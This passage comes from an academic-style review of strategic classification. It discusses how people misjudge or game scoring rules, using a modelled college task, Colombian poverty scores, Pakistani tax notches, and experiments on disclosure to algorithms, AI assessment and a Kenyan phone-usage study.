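where k₁ and k₂ are positive and the same for every feature. (In the full model, changing one feature can also change others, and the weight includes those effects.) More doubt about a feature means less effort on it. But if the applicant is equally unsure about all of them, the denominators are equal and the proportions stay the same as under certainty. A general distrust of the chart therefore wouldn't even out effort in this case. The applicant would have to distrust the most important bar in particular.

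With linear costs, an applicant who faces no uncertainty can put all their effort into one feature, but Efthymiou and colleagues prove that uncertainty can make it best to use several. This is relevant to the college task, where returns are constant within each block of hours.

Doubts about the weights in the college chart wouldn't be independent, because the weights add up to 1. If the résumé counts for less than the chart shows, the cover letter must count for more. Efthymiou and colleagues' general formula allows for such links, and under it the applicant's best response moves closer to equal changes as doubt grows. The ten-hour task shows why. Splitting the time evenly raises both features by 22.5 points, so the score rises by 22.5 whatever the weights are. The best plan under the chart's weights adds 25.6 if they are right but only 20 if the two features count equally. A cautious person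 who needed 22 more points could reasonably choose the even split.

This argument requires the applicant to know how many points they need. Participants in the college task had no cutoff to aim for, and someone who doubts the weights doesn't know their current score either. They can still make their final score safe by bringing both features to the same level. This takes 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the other feature, and gives a score of 70 under any weights. In the unbalanced two-feature version, this is also the best plan, so caution about the final score can't explain why people gave the résumé too little. In the balanced version, the same caution would lead people to spend extra hours on the résumé, which would look like a naive wish to fix the lowest number.

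Hedging could still play a part if participants thought about points gained rather than the final score. They might also have read the chart correctly but distrusted it, believing that the true weights were more equal than the displayed ones.

### An experiment to separate them

The hours each participant chose, if published, would help distinguish these explanations. A cluster at 5 hours on the résumé would suggest that participants split their time equally, while a cluster at 6 would suggest that they misperceived the weights or left it too early.

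A new experiment could better distinguish the explanations by changing the returns and the starting scores. Suppose the weights stay at 0.78 and 0.22, but the résumé starts at 60, the cover letter starts at 40, and every hour spent on either adds a constant 3 points. The best plan would be to spend all ten hours on the résumé, and people who underrate it should still do so as long as they think it matters more than the cover letter. Equal splitters would give it 5 hours, and people who even out the scores would give it less than 2. The return on the résumé would never drop, so if people who left it early under the original schedule now stayed, the drop was probably why they had left.

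To find out whether people misread the chart or misjudge the schedule, the researchers should ask them for the weights before they allocate their time, then work out the best plan for the weights each person states. Under the original schedule, someone who states 0.78 for the résumé and gives it 6 hours read the chart correctly and made their mistake when allocating the time. If they state 0.6 instead, they misread the chart, and 6 hours is the best response to the weights they stated.

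The stated weights may be unreliable. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, found that people are biased towards even splits when they divide belief as well as money. A participant asked to share 100 points of importance among four features might therefore give answers that are too even without having misread anything. The researchers could avoid this problem by asking which would raise the score more, one extra point on the résumé or two on the cover letter, and varying the numbers until the participant's answer switches. Half the participants should get these questions only after they have allocated their effort, in case answering them makes people pay more attention to the weights.

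Researchers could test for equal splitting with four features just by changing the headings. If the chart lists the interview under one heading and the three written items under another, people who divide their time evenly between headings will give the interview 5 hours instead of 2.5. The weights and the best plan stay the same, so people who use the weights have no reason to change their answer.

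A separate comparison could test whether participants spread their time evenly because they doubt the chart. Half of them would get a calculator that applies the displayed weights and would be paid for every point of the final score. If they still spread their time as evenly as the others, distrust is unlikely to be the cause. The calculator should accept only final feature scores, not hours, or it would solve the allocation problem for them.

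## Whether people try at all, and where they stop

Participants in the college task had to spend all ten hours and could not be rejected. A real applicant also has to decide whether it is worth trying and when the application is good enough. Someone who misjudges the weights also misjudges their current score, so they can get both decisions wrong.

### One misreading, opposite errors

In the earlier example, the college gives the résumé a weight of 0.8 and the cover letter 0.2, and accepts anyone who scores 60. Costs are again squared. Suppose some applicants believe the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. These beliefs correspond to a γ of about 0.56 on the Prelec curve, which would also produce the 6/4 split in the two-feature college task.

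An applicant who starts with 40 for the résumé and 60 for the cover letter has a true score of 44 but believes it is 47. To gain the 13 points they think they need, they add 15.5 points to the résumé and 8.3 to the cover letter, which they believe brings their score to exactly 60. Their true score is now 58.1, and the college rejects them.

Another applicant starts with 60 for the résumé and 20 for the cover letter. Their true score is 52, but they believe it is 46. They add 16.7 points to the résumé and 9.0 to the cover letter, which raises their true score to 67.2. They get in, but use 360 units when 94 would have been enough.

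Both applicants hold the same wrong belief and make no mistake in the arithmetic. What differs is which of their documents is stronger. Shifting 0.15 of the weight from the résumé to the cover letter changes a person's score by 0.15 × (cover letter − résumé). Since each applicant stops when the score they believe in reaches 60,

true final score = 60 + 0.15 × (final résumé − final cover letter).

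People will fall short if their cover letter is still stronger than their résumé when they stop, and overshoot if their résumé is stronger. A college that saw only the final scores might think the first group was lazy and the second zealous.

The overshooting applicant also put too much work into the résumé, 16.7 points when 9.4 would have been right, despite underrating it. This could hardly happen in the college task, where total hours were fixed, so underrating a feature meant giving it fewer hours. When the task is to reach a threshold, people who think they are far from it can put too much work into every feature.

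### Six kinds of departure

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive six ways people who misperceive the weights can depart from the best response. In their model, a budget limits how far each person will go. In the table below, acceptance is instead worth 600 units, which has the same effect. The true and perceived weights are the same as above, and the starting points are illustrative.

| Start (résumé, cover letter) | True score | Believed score | What the applicant does | True final score | Reward minus cost | Same, for the best response |
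|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 80) | 56 | 60.5 | Nothing, believing they are already in | 56 | 0 | 576 |
| (50, 10) | 42 | 36 | Nothing, believing it is too far | 42 | 0 | 124 |
| (30, 70) | 38 | 44 | Tries, though success costs too much | 55.3 | −470 | 0 |
| (70, 30) | 62 | 56 | Tries, though already in | 66.3 | 571 | 600 |
| (40, 60) | 44 | 47 | Undershoots | 58.1 | −310 | 224 |
| (60, 20) | 52 | 46 | Overshoots | 67.2 | 240 | 506 |

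Of the applicants here who do nothing, the one who starts at (50, 80) loses the most, because 24 units of effort would have got them in. The applicant at (50, 10) loses much less, because getting in would have used up most of the reward. The amount lost to needless effort also varies. Someone who is already accepted wastes 29 units on a little extra polish, while someone with no worthwhile route to acceptance wastes 470.

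In these examples, overrating one's score does more harm than underrating it. All three applicants who overrate their scores are rejected, two of them after paying, while two of the three who underrate theirs are accepted. This happens because the reward is all-or-nothing, though the exact losses depend on the starting points.

These six cases are deductions from a model, and the college task measured none of them. We have to look at thresholds outside the laboratory to see whether people try to game a classifier and where they stop.

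### Poverty scores in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed families for a Census of the Poor, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and later other benefits. The score was a weighted sum of answers about housing, utilities, education and household members, much like the linear classifiers in the theory.

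Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents and found that in 1998 the number of people dropped sharply at a score of exactly 47, and that the drop grew in the following years. Before 1998, they could not distinguish the drop from zero. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, and the distribution of those scores was smooth at 47.

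By their rough estimate, about three million people in a country of about 40 million had their scores changed. That is a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys.

Officials, rather than the families being scored, seem to have done most of this cheating. In one municipality, interviewers supposedly saw about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records also listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. Across the country, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97 per cent of them fell below the threshold. Recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had usually changed the answers rather than the scores themselves.

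The officials' motive was probably to win votes. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election. Some families also cheated, reportedly by hiding their belongings or borrowing children for the interview. But lying by families would not explain why the drop appeared exactly at the threshold, just after officials received the formula.

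The Colombian data therefore show a strong response to a known threshold by officials who had the formula in a pamphlet and could enter whatever answers they liked. We can infer little from this about how an ordinary applicant would respond. Even these officials overshot the threshold, since a score of 31 is 16 points lower than necessary. That is hardly irrational when going lower has no downside and copying one set of answers is easier than composing thousands.

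### Tax brackets in Pakistan

Between 2006 and 2009, each bracket of Pakistan's income tax for the self-employed had a single rate that applied to the person's whole income. Someone who earned one rupee more than 500,000 therefore owed an extra 12,500 rupees, a jump that economists call a notch. Someone who reported 505,000 rupees had less left after tax than someone who reported 500,000.

*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) measures how many people fail to respond to these notches. People in a range of incomes just above each cutoff could earn less and end up with both more money and more free time. Nobody who knows the rule and can adjust their income freely should be in that range, whatever their preferences.

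The chapter version by Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, uses data from about four million tax returns. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the incomes away from each cutoff to estimate how many people would have been near it without the notch, and compared that estimate with the actual number.

| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people just below the cutoff, relative to the number expected in one narrow income band | 1.7 to 5.5 times | 0.3 to 0.8 times |
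| People still in the range where earning less would pay, relative to the number expected there | 51 to 86 per cent | As much as 90 per cent |

People clearly responded at every cutoff studied, but in most cases a majority of those who should have moved did not. Self-employed people who didn't move gave up at least 2.5 per cent of their gross income.

Not all of these people are irrational. Many wage earners have contracts that fix their hours and pay, and employers report most wages to the tax authority. The self-employed report their own income and could more easily have reported less, though those who had already earned the money would have had to lie.

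Still, confusion was part of it. Taxpayers had to work out their own tax, and some entered an amount that did not match the income they declared. Waseem reports this inconsistency in roughly 15 to 30 per cent of returns in the ranges where earning less would have left the taxpayer with more money after tax, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of those just below the cutoffs. Almost everyone who started in one of these ranges had left within three years, although new people kept arriving. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), an earlier version of the study, found that people with filing experience were less likely to be in these ranges and that people who had made the mistake before were more likely to repeat it.

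Most people who responded to the income cutoffs stopped very close to them. But the method would miss anyone who went much further, because it counts only the excess of people just below the cutoff.

Under a different rule, some people may have gone well past the line. Pakistan taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if at least half of their income came from self-employment, so those near the line had a reason to bring the share below half. Many did, but their shares were more spread out, and the excess just below half was too small to account for everyone missing from above it. A possible reason is that the share depends on two incomes, and a taxpayer who can't predict both exactly would be wise to leave a margin.

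### When trying is a gamble

In the standard model, an applicant who reaches the boundary is certain to be accepted. In practice, people may pay for a course or qualification and still be turned down, so some will decide not to try.

This kind of abstention can be rational, since a person with little to fall back on has good reason to avoid a gamble that a richer person would accept. Even someone indifferent to risk will stay out if attempts fail so often that the average return is negative. An institution that sees few applications from a disadvantaged group therefore can't conclude that its members have misunderstood the rule.

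### Should there be a gap at the cutoff?

Jagadeesan and colleagues reject the standard model as a description of populations because the pile-up and gap it predicts at the threshold are often missing. They prove that if the distribution of features changes in response to a classifier and is still smooth afterwards, no cost function of the usual kind can explain the change. Besides the credit scores and exam marks discussed earlier, they cite restaurant ratings on Yelp, which rounds averages to the nearest half star. This gives restaurants an incentive to use fake reviews to push their average just over a rounding point, but the averages show no significant jump there.

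Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that differences in people's costs change who moves but not where they stop. The usual cost functions start at zero and rise continuously with distance, so a person a hundredth of a point short of the threshold can get the full reward at almost no cost. The model therefore predicts that nobody stays just below the threshold, however high their costs for larger changes.

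Letting people settle for a nearly optimal response doesn't fill the gap either. They may go a little past the boundary, which spreads out the pile-up, but they lose the entire reward if they stop a little short.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that a tiny change takes little effort. Finding out about a rule and filling in a new form take time, whether the person needs one more point or ten. Because of this fixed cost, some people just short of the boundary will rationally stay there. People who have never noticed the rule will stay there too. Waseem describes a model in which fixed costs vary between people, and it predicts that the gap will partly fill while the pile-up stays sharp. The Pakistani returns roughly match this prediction, with the sides reversed because taxpayers want to be below the cutoff. If nine in ten people don't respond, the gap is only a 10 per cent dip,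 which would be easy to miss in a smaller data set.

Different costs and inattention can therefore explain a missing gap, but not a missing pile-up. If some people respond and can hit the cutoff precisely, they should gather there, as they did in Pakistan. The pile-up should disappear too only if those who respond can't control their score exactly or are wrong about where the cutoff is. Yelp may be a case of poor control, since a restaurant can post fake reviews but can't decide what its customers write. The number of restaurants that cheat may also be too small to make a visible difference.

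Smooth data are therefore good evidence against the standard model as it is usually written, with full information, exact control and no fixed costs, but much weaker evidence that people reason badly. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose replacing the model with one in which each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with errors that average out to zero. Some people then stop short and others go too far, so the overall distribution is smooth.

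Errors that everyone shares can also have this effect. If every applicant to the college believed the weights were 0.65 and 0.35, they would all stop where they thought the boundary was. Their true scores would be scattered on both sides of 60, like the 58.1 and 67.2 of the two applicants above, and a chart of those scores might show no pile-up. A chart with the résumé on one axis and the cover letter on the other would reveal the pile-up, because the applicants who had moved would lie along a straight line with the wrong slope. The slope would also give the weights they had in mind.

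## What people do when they must guess the rule

Participants in the college task saw the exact weights, and the Colombian officials had the formula in a pamphlet. Most people judged by an algorithm are not told its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) points out that some companies hide the details of their models to protect trade secrets. People who don't know the rule must first guess what it rewards and then decide how to respond, and they can make a mistake at either step.

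### A wrong belief or a failure to optimise

The college applicant in the earlier example wrongly believes that the résumé and the cover letter count equally, so the applicant adds 10 points to each and scores 54 instead of 60. This is the best response to that belief, so the lower score comes entirely from the belief being wrong.

Suppose a second applicant with the same starting scores has found out the true weights but, like the first, adds 10 points to each document. This person has failed to optimise, because they knew enough to get in. Anyone who sees only the two applications will find them identical.

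The outcome can be just as misleading. A third applicant wrongly believes the weights are equal and adds 16 points to each document. By their own calculation they have overshot by 6 points, but their true score is exactly 60 because the overshoot cancels out their mistake about the weights.

To tell these applicants apart, a researcher has to ask them what they think the rule is. Publishing the rule would help the first applicant but not the second. (Someone may also be unsure of the rule rather than wrong about it, and then spreading effort can be a sensible hedge.)

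### Hiding answers from an algorithm

Hagenbach and Salas (2025), in *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, measured both choices and beliefs. They recruited 970 people in the United States, who answered six two-option questions about their gender, whether they were married or living with a partner, whether they had children, how much music they listened to, whether they preferred chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and whether they favoured nuclear power. In each of four rounds, one of these answers became the target, and subjects tried to stop an algorithm from guessing it. They could choose which of their six answers to show the algorithm, but they could not lie.

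The algorithm was a naive Bayes classifier trained on data from about 500 other people. It treated each disclosed answer as separate evidence, added up that evidence, and drew no conclusions from hidden answers. Subjects started each round with £3.20. They lost 20 pence for each answer they hid, plus £2 times the probability the algorithm gave to their true answer. Hiding an answer therefore paid off only if it lowered that probability by more than 10 percentage points.

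Everyone should hide the target itself, because disclosing it gives the answer away. Whether to hide anything else depends on how the other answers correlate with the target. Ice cream and music were practically unrelated to the other answers, so for those targets it was best to hide nothing more. Marriage was correlated with having children, and men were more likely than women to favour nuclear power. A married parent should hide both their marital status and that they have children. An unmarried parent should hide only their marital status, because disclosing that they have children will lead the algorithm to guess wrong. About a quarter of subjects were exceptions to the marriage pattern, and about a third were exceptions to the nuclear power pattern.

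The researchers told half the subjects only that the algorithm would use the disclosed answers to deduce the target. They told the other half that it had also learned correlations from about 500 earlier participants, and they expected this to help. The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns cover only the rounds in which subjects hid the target, and show how many could name the most closely related question or knew that there was none.

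| Target | Related question | Optimal, basic information | Optimal, told about correlations | Correct belief, basic information | Correct belief, told about correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | None | 50 | 37 | 53 | 45 |
| Music | None | 43 | 32 | 52 | 37 |
| Marriage | Children | 34 | 32 | 80 | 84 |
| Nuclear power | Gender | 22 | 23 | 22 | 33 |
| All rounds | | 37 | 31 | 52 | 50 |

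Both overall rates of optimal play are low for this task. Hiding only the target was optimal in 65 per cent of rounds, so someone who always did that, without thinking about correlations, would have played optimally almost twice as often as the average subject.

The extra information lowered the rate because it led people to look for correlations that didn't exist. More people came to believe that ice cream or music was related to something else, and they paid to hide answers that revealed nothing. With nuclear power, the information helped people see that gender mattered, but not in which direction. More subjects hid their gender, which was right for those who fitted the pattern and wrong for the rest, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Most people already knew that marriage and children go together, so they had little to learn.

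The wording of the longer instructions may partly explain the effect. They illustrated correlation with the example of whether women listen to more music than men. Music was one of the unrelated targets, and correct beliefs fell most for it. But optimal play fell at least as much for ice cream, which the instructions didn't mention, so the example can't explain the whole effect.

### Knowing the link and still missing the answer

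After the game, Hagenbach and Salas asked subjects about their beliefs, paying 10 pence for each correct answer, and checked whether subjects had acted on the correlations they reported. In rounds where subjects hid the target, 55 per cent of choices were consistent with the reported beliefs. Hagenbach and Salas contrast this with the 34 per cent of choices that were optimal, but that figure includes rounds where subjects disclosed the target. Without those rounds, about 42 per cent of choices were optimal, which narrows the gap from 21 percentage points to about 13.

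Consistency was almost the same with the extra information (54 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). The information therefore seems to have changed what people believed rather than how well they acted on those beliefs. However, people may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit choices they had already made. The measure also counts unmarried parents as inconsistent if they cleverly disclosed that they had children.

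The marriage rounds are the best evidence that people failed to optimise. About 80 per cent of subjects knew that children were the clue, but only a third played optimally. Subjects also disclosed the target itself in a fifth of all rounds, which hardly any belief about correlations could justify.

Some people did work out that they could mislead the algorithm. With the basic information, 34 per cent of subjects who went against the marriage pattern hid only the target, compared with 15 per cent of those who fitted it. If 15 per cent of people would do this without thinking, then about one in five of those who went against the pattern understood that it would mislead the algorithm.

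Hiding an answer unnecessarily cost 20 pence, but only one of the four rounds counted for payment, so the expected cost was 5 pence. People who learned about the correlations hid 1.97 answers on average, up from 1.88. The information made optimal play less common, but most of the added mistakes cost little.

### Lying about risk and about films

In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023) gave participants a survey on which they could lie. A statistical model used the answers to set the price at which each participant could buy a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning £5. The researchers had trained the model on answers from people who had no reason to lie. Participants knew that a model would set their price, but not how it used each answer.

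In one version, the survey asked about investments, insurance and other topics involving risk, so people could easily guess that a cautious answer would suggest they wouldn't pay much for a lottery ticket. Their answers differed from those of the training group on seven of the ten questions, and their prices were significantly lower. In the other version, people rated film genres. Only two of the ten ratings differed, and prices did not fall significantly.

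Participants could also pay to hide their answers and get a standard price instead. Fewer did so in the film version, where the main mistake was not paying to hide when the standard price would have been lower. They seem to have thought their taste in films hardly mattered. In the experiment by Hagenbach and Salas, those who learned about correlations made the opposite mistake of seeing too many links. In both experiments, people did better when the link was obvious than when it was obscure.

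### Presenting oneself to an AI

Job applicants often know even less. They may know that an AI will assess them, but not what it measures. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found in 12 studies with 13,342 participants that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI rather than a human is assessing them.

The table shows the eight studies in the main article. Studies 1 to 3 asked people to imagine applying for a college or a job. The pilot used two advertisements for an event planner on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and the later studies offered a place in a paid research pool.

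| Study | Participants | At stake | Measure of self-presentation | AI | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | A freelance job | Self-rating, 7 = strongly analytical | 4.41 | 4.02 | d = 0.25 |
| 1 | 513 | Nothing | Analytical approach, out of 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | d = 0.44 |
| 2 | 1,166 | Nothing | Thinking or feeling, lower = more analytical | 2.54 | 3.00 | d = 0.30 |
| 3 | 1,138 | Nothing | Analytical approach, out of 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 | d = 0.26 |
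| 4 | 1,789 | Research pool | Ranking, lower = more analytical | 16 | 18 | r = 0.11 |
| 5a | 2,321 | Research pool | Ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.10 |
| 5b | 2,370 | Research pool | Ranking | 19 | 20 | r = 0.06 |
| 6 | 2,330 | Research pool | Ranking | 18 | 20 | r = 0.15 |

Here d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, and r measures association in ranked data. In the ranking task, people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, and the researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical ones. The total is 10 if all four come first and 26 if all four come last. The table gives the median totals.

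The ranking effects are roughly 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than most effects in the hypothetical studies. The incentives may have made people more careful, but the studies also used different measures. The Upwork result comes from real applicants, though Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee random assignment on the platform.

Study 1 also measured how strongly participants believed that the AI and the human put analytical qualities first. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI 5.79 and the human 4.19. This gap of 1.23 standard deviations is much larger than the change in how people presented themselves.

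Studies 5a and 5b were designed to change the belief. In Study 5a, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. They then ranked their attributes much as people did for a human assessor, with a median of 20. In Study 5b, some participants had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. Their median was 21, so they presented themselves as less analytical than participants with a human assessor did.

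This is good evidence that beliefs affect self-presentation, with two reservations. In Study 5a, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to write something, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups, so those who stayed may not be typical. The instructions in Study 5b also came close to telling participants what to emphasise. In a pretest, the same exercise made beliefs about the AI match those about a human, but in the main study it shifted the rankings further than that, perhaps because participants followed what the instructions seemed to suggest.

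### Direction without a benchmark

These results don't show whether people over-react or under-react to AI assessment, because the best response can't be worked out without a known scoring rule. If the AI gives no credit for being analytical, any shift toward analytical traits is too much. If it rewards those traits heavily and claiming them has no downside, people should put all four analytical attributes first. The median of 16 in Study 4 was well short of that, but participants may have wanted to be honest or may have been unsure what the algorithm rewarded.

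In Study 3, some people described themselves with no assessor. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. These differences show how far people moved from their usual self-description, but not how far they should have moved.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) did have actual scores. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, and told some that ChatGPT would judge the results and others that a human would. A caption in the top 30 per cent for its image earned a dollar. Both kinds of grader later scored every caption out of 9, so we can see how well people did with the grader they were writing for.

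ChatGPT gave lower marks to people who wrote for ChatGPT than to people who wrote for a human (6.05 compared with 6.32), even though the first group wrote longer captions and ChatGPT rewarded length. The people who wrote for humans averaged 22 fewer characters per caption. Almog and colleagues suggest that these writers expected humans to prefer shorter captions, but the human graders rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did, so the shorter captions lowered their marks by about 0.2 points.

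That looks like a wrong guess about the rule, but the researchers didn't ask people what they thought the graders wanted, so we can't tell why their writing didn't fit the scoring rule. Motivation could also have played a part. People who wrote for a human said a high mark made them happier, and people who wrote for ChatGPT were twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere.

### Moving towards one's score

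*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) studied what happens when people learn their score after the decision. Its 566 participants played borrowers in an investment game. An investor can keep 10 units or hand them over to the borrower, who then receives 30 units and can repay any amount, including nothing. The participants had earlier filled in a questionnaire without knowing its purpose, and a machine-learning model used their answers to predict whether they would repay more than 10 units.

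Borrowers had no opportunity to game the model. By the time they chose a repayment, they could no longer affect the investor's decision either, so a borrower who cared only about money would repay nothing, whatever the prediction was. But people usually repay something, partly because they feel others expect it. Bauer and Gill wanted to know whether the prediction changes what people think others expect.

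There were five conditions. The baseline had no prediction, and in the other four, borrowers learned of a prediction made by either the algorithm or human experts, which the investor either had or had not seen. Each borrower chose a repayment for both possible predictions before finding out which applied. Borrowers also guessed how much the investor expected and could earn a bonus for a good guess. The table gives the averages in units.

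| Condition | Repaid after a good prediction | Repaid after a bad prediction | Believed expectation, good | Believed expectation, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, investor saw it | 13.45 | 9.13 | 13.76 | 5.79 |
| Algorithm, investor did not | 13.22 | 10.45 | 13.96 | 9.14 |
| Experts, investor saw it | 13.77 | 12.03 | 13.77 | 6.37 |
| Experts, investor did not | 13.58 | 10.74 | 14.44 | 10.27 |

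In the baseline, borrowers repaid 12.15 units and thought the investor expected 12.56. Those who learned the algorithm's prediction moved towards it, whether it was good or bad. The fall after a bad prediction was larger when the investor had seen it and invested anyway. Bauer and Gill think the prediction works as an anchor, a first number that people adjust too little. They suggest that an investor who ignores a bad prediction also gives the borrower an excuse, because the borrower can decide that this investor doesn't expect much.

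Repayments changed significantly only among borrowers whose prediction did not match their inclination, and hardly changed among the rest. Borrowers inclined to repay well but given a bad prediction cut their repayment from 13.73 units to 9.49. Those inclined to repay little but given a good prediction raised theirs from 9.41 to 12.46. Bauer and Gill judged these inclinations from a single survey question, which correctly predicted behaviour for only 63 per cent of people in the baseline, so they must have put many borrowers in the wrong group.

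The results for expert predictions are another reason to measure beliefs and choices separately, because borrowers' beliefs about what the investor expected were not enough to predict what they repaid. When the investor had seen a bad prediction, borrowers thought the investor expected about 6 units, whether the prediction came from experts or from the algorithm. But they repaid 12.03 units when it came from experts and only 9.13 when it came from the algorithm. Bauer and Gill suggest that people see ignoring an expert as a real act of trust that deserves a reward.

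Telling people their scores also made the algorithm look more accurate, although the model itself was the same. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen good repayer above a bad one, a common measure of accuracy, rose from 0.567 to 0.603 when borrowers knew their predictions and knew that investors had seen them. Asking each borrower to choose for both predictions side by side may have exaggerated the difference. The lower repayments also apply only when an investor overrides a bad prediction, which happened in about 15 per cent of cases in the pilot study.

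### Would publishing the rule help?

No participant in these experiments saw the weights. Hagenbach and Salas explained in general terms how an algorithm works, and people invented correlations. Goergen and colleagues revealed only who the assessor was, so people relied on a stereotype of AI. Bauer and Gill disclosed the score, which changed the behaviour the model was meant to predict. These results are a reason to be cautious about partial disclosure, but they don't show what would happen if people could see the whole rule.

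In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, a magazine article about their research, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) recommend "radical transparency" about what the AI evaluates. Transparency should correct the stereotype, but the recommendation goes beyond their evidence, since the main experiments changed what people believed about AI in general and did not show anyone the real criteria. Transparency might also replace a misguided response with a better-informed attempt to game the system.

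*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that institutions can usually disclose a good deal without encouraging gaming. People game a rule only when changing a characteristic is worthwhile for them and raises their score without making them more suitable. When people raise their scores by really improving, the institution has little reason to keep the rule secret.

Theorists disagree about whether secrecy protects the institution, largely because they make different assumptions about what people know. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports a simulation in which a fully transparent classifier that accounts for gaming is 88.4 per cent accurate. Accuracy rises to 94.5 per cent if people know only that the rule is one of two, and to 99.2 per cent if they know only that it is one of three. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*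 (2025) instead assumes that people respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, and shows that hiding the current one can lead the institution to make more mistakes.

The experiments suggest that people guess in a less orderly way, noticing obvious links, missing obscure ones and, when prompted, seeing some that don't exist. To choose between keeping a rule secret and disclosing it based on evidence, researchers would need to give some people the actual rule and others only a general idea of it, with money at stake for both groups, as a field experiment in Kenya did.

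## Gaming for money in daily life: a field experiment in Kenya

From July 2019 to January 2020, a smartphone app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones and paid them by rules based on those records. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, modelled the app on digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan at the time, and borrowers had a reason to find out what the lenders looked for. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

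Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they paid participants cash instead. Some participants saw the full rule and others saw only its purpose.

### What the app rewarded

The app ran in the background and recorded over 1,000 features, including calls, texts, battery level and which apps people opened. Each week it offered every participant one of three kinds of "challenge", assigned at random.

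In control weeks, participants received a small fixed payment without having to do anything. Simple challenges paid for a single behaviour, at a rate of, for example, 3 shillings for each text sent after 6 p.m. or 10 shillings for each call received during working hours. (A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.) The researchers drew the rate at random from six levels, two of which were penalties. Complex challenges, which came last, paid people for resembling a certain type of person. In one, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made the app classify them as high earners.

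Each complex challenge used a linear formula with at most three features. Participants for whom the rule was hidden saw only the target and the maximum payment. The others also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

Weekly payments ranged from 50 to 1,000 shillings ($0.50 to $10), although the maximum was 250 shillings until October 2019. Disclosed complex challenges paid between $3.50 and $4 on average, a little less than a typical digital loan.

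Between those limits, payment rose steadily with the score. The experiment shows which behaviours people changed and by how much, but it can't show whether people overshoot or undershoot an acceptance threshold, because it didn't have one.

### From a reward to a cost

Björkegren and colleagues assume that each person has a usual level of each behaviour, x₀, and that moving away from it has a squared cost. Someone who earns β cents for each unit of a behaviour then chooses the level x that maximises

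βx − ½c(x − x₀)²,

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. One more unit earns β and costs c(x − x₀), so the person stops when the two are equal:

x − x₀ = β ÷ c.

A researcher who sets the reward and observes the change can therefore calculate the cost. In the simple challenges, people sent about 24.5 more texts a week for each extra cent per text, so c is 1 ÷ 24.5, or 0.041. At a reward of one cent, the last of those texts costs the sender as much as it earns. Together, they earn 24.5 cents and cost about 12, for a gain of about 12 cents. Doubling the reward would double the number of extra texts and quadruple their total cost.

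The final estimate for texts is slightly lower, at 0.035, because Björkegren and colleagues estimate the costs of all the behaviours together and let people differ in how easily they change. Their procedure also pulls uncertain responses towards zero, which raises the corresponding costs.

### Which behaviours changed

The table shows five of the behaviours that the simple challenges rewarded. The estimates compare each person's behaviour with their own behaviour in other weeks and adjust for changes that affected everyone.

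| Behaviour rewarded | Weekly change per cent of reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | +24.5 | 16.1 |
| Calls to or from non-contacts at weekends | +1.2 | 0.9 |
| Outgoing calls that nobody answered | +1.2 | 0.8 |
| Incoming calls missed | +0.7 | 0.4 |
| People called during working hours | +0.5 | 0.3 |

None of these five estimates is clearly different from zero on its own, but taken together, the responses to rewards had less than a one in a thousand chance of arising by luck. People did respond to the money, though the size of each response is uncertain.

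Rewarding one behaviour sometimes seemed to change another. When people earned money for missing calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. But only about 5 per cent of the side effects tested were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce, so the researchers left them out of the cost estimates.

According to those estimates, texts were the easiest behaviour to change. Making a call had a cost of 0.48, about 14 times that of sending a text, and receiving a call had a cost of 1.11. Complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, had much higher costs.

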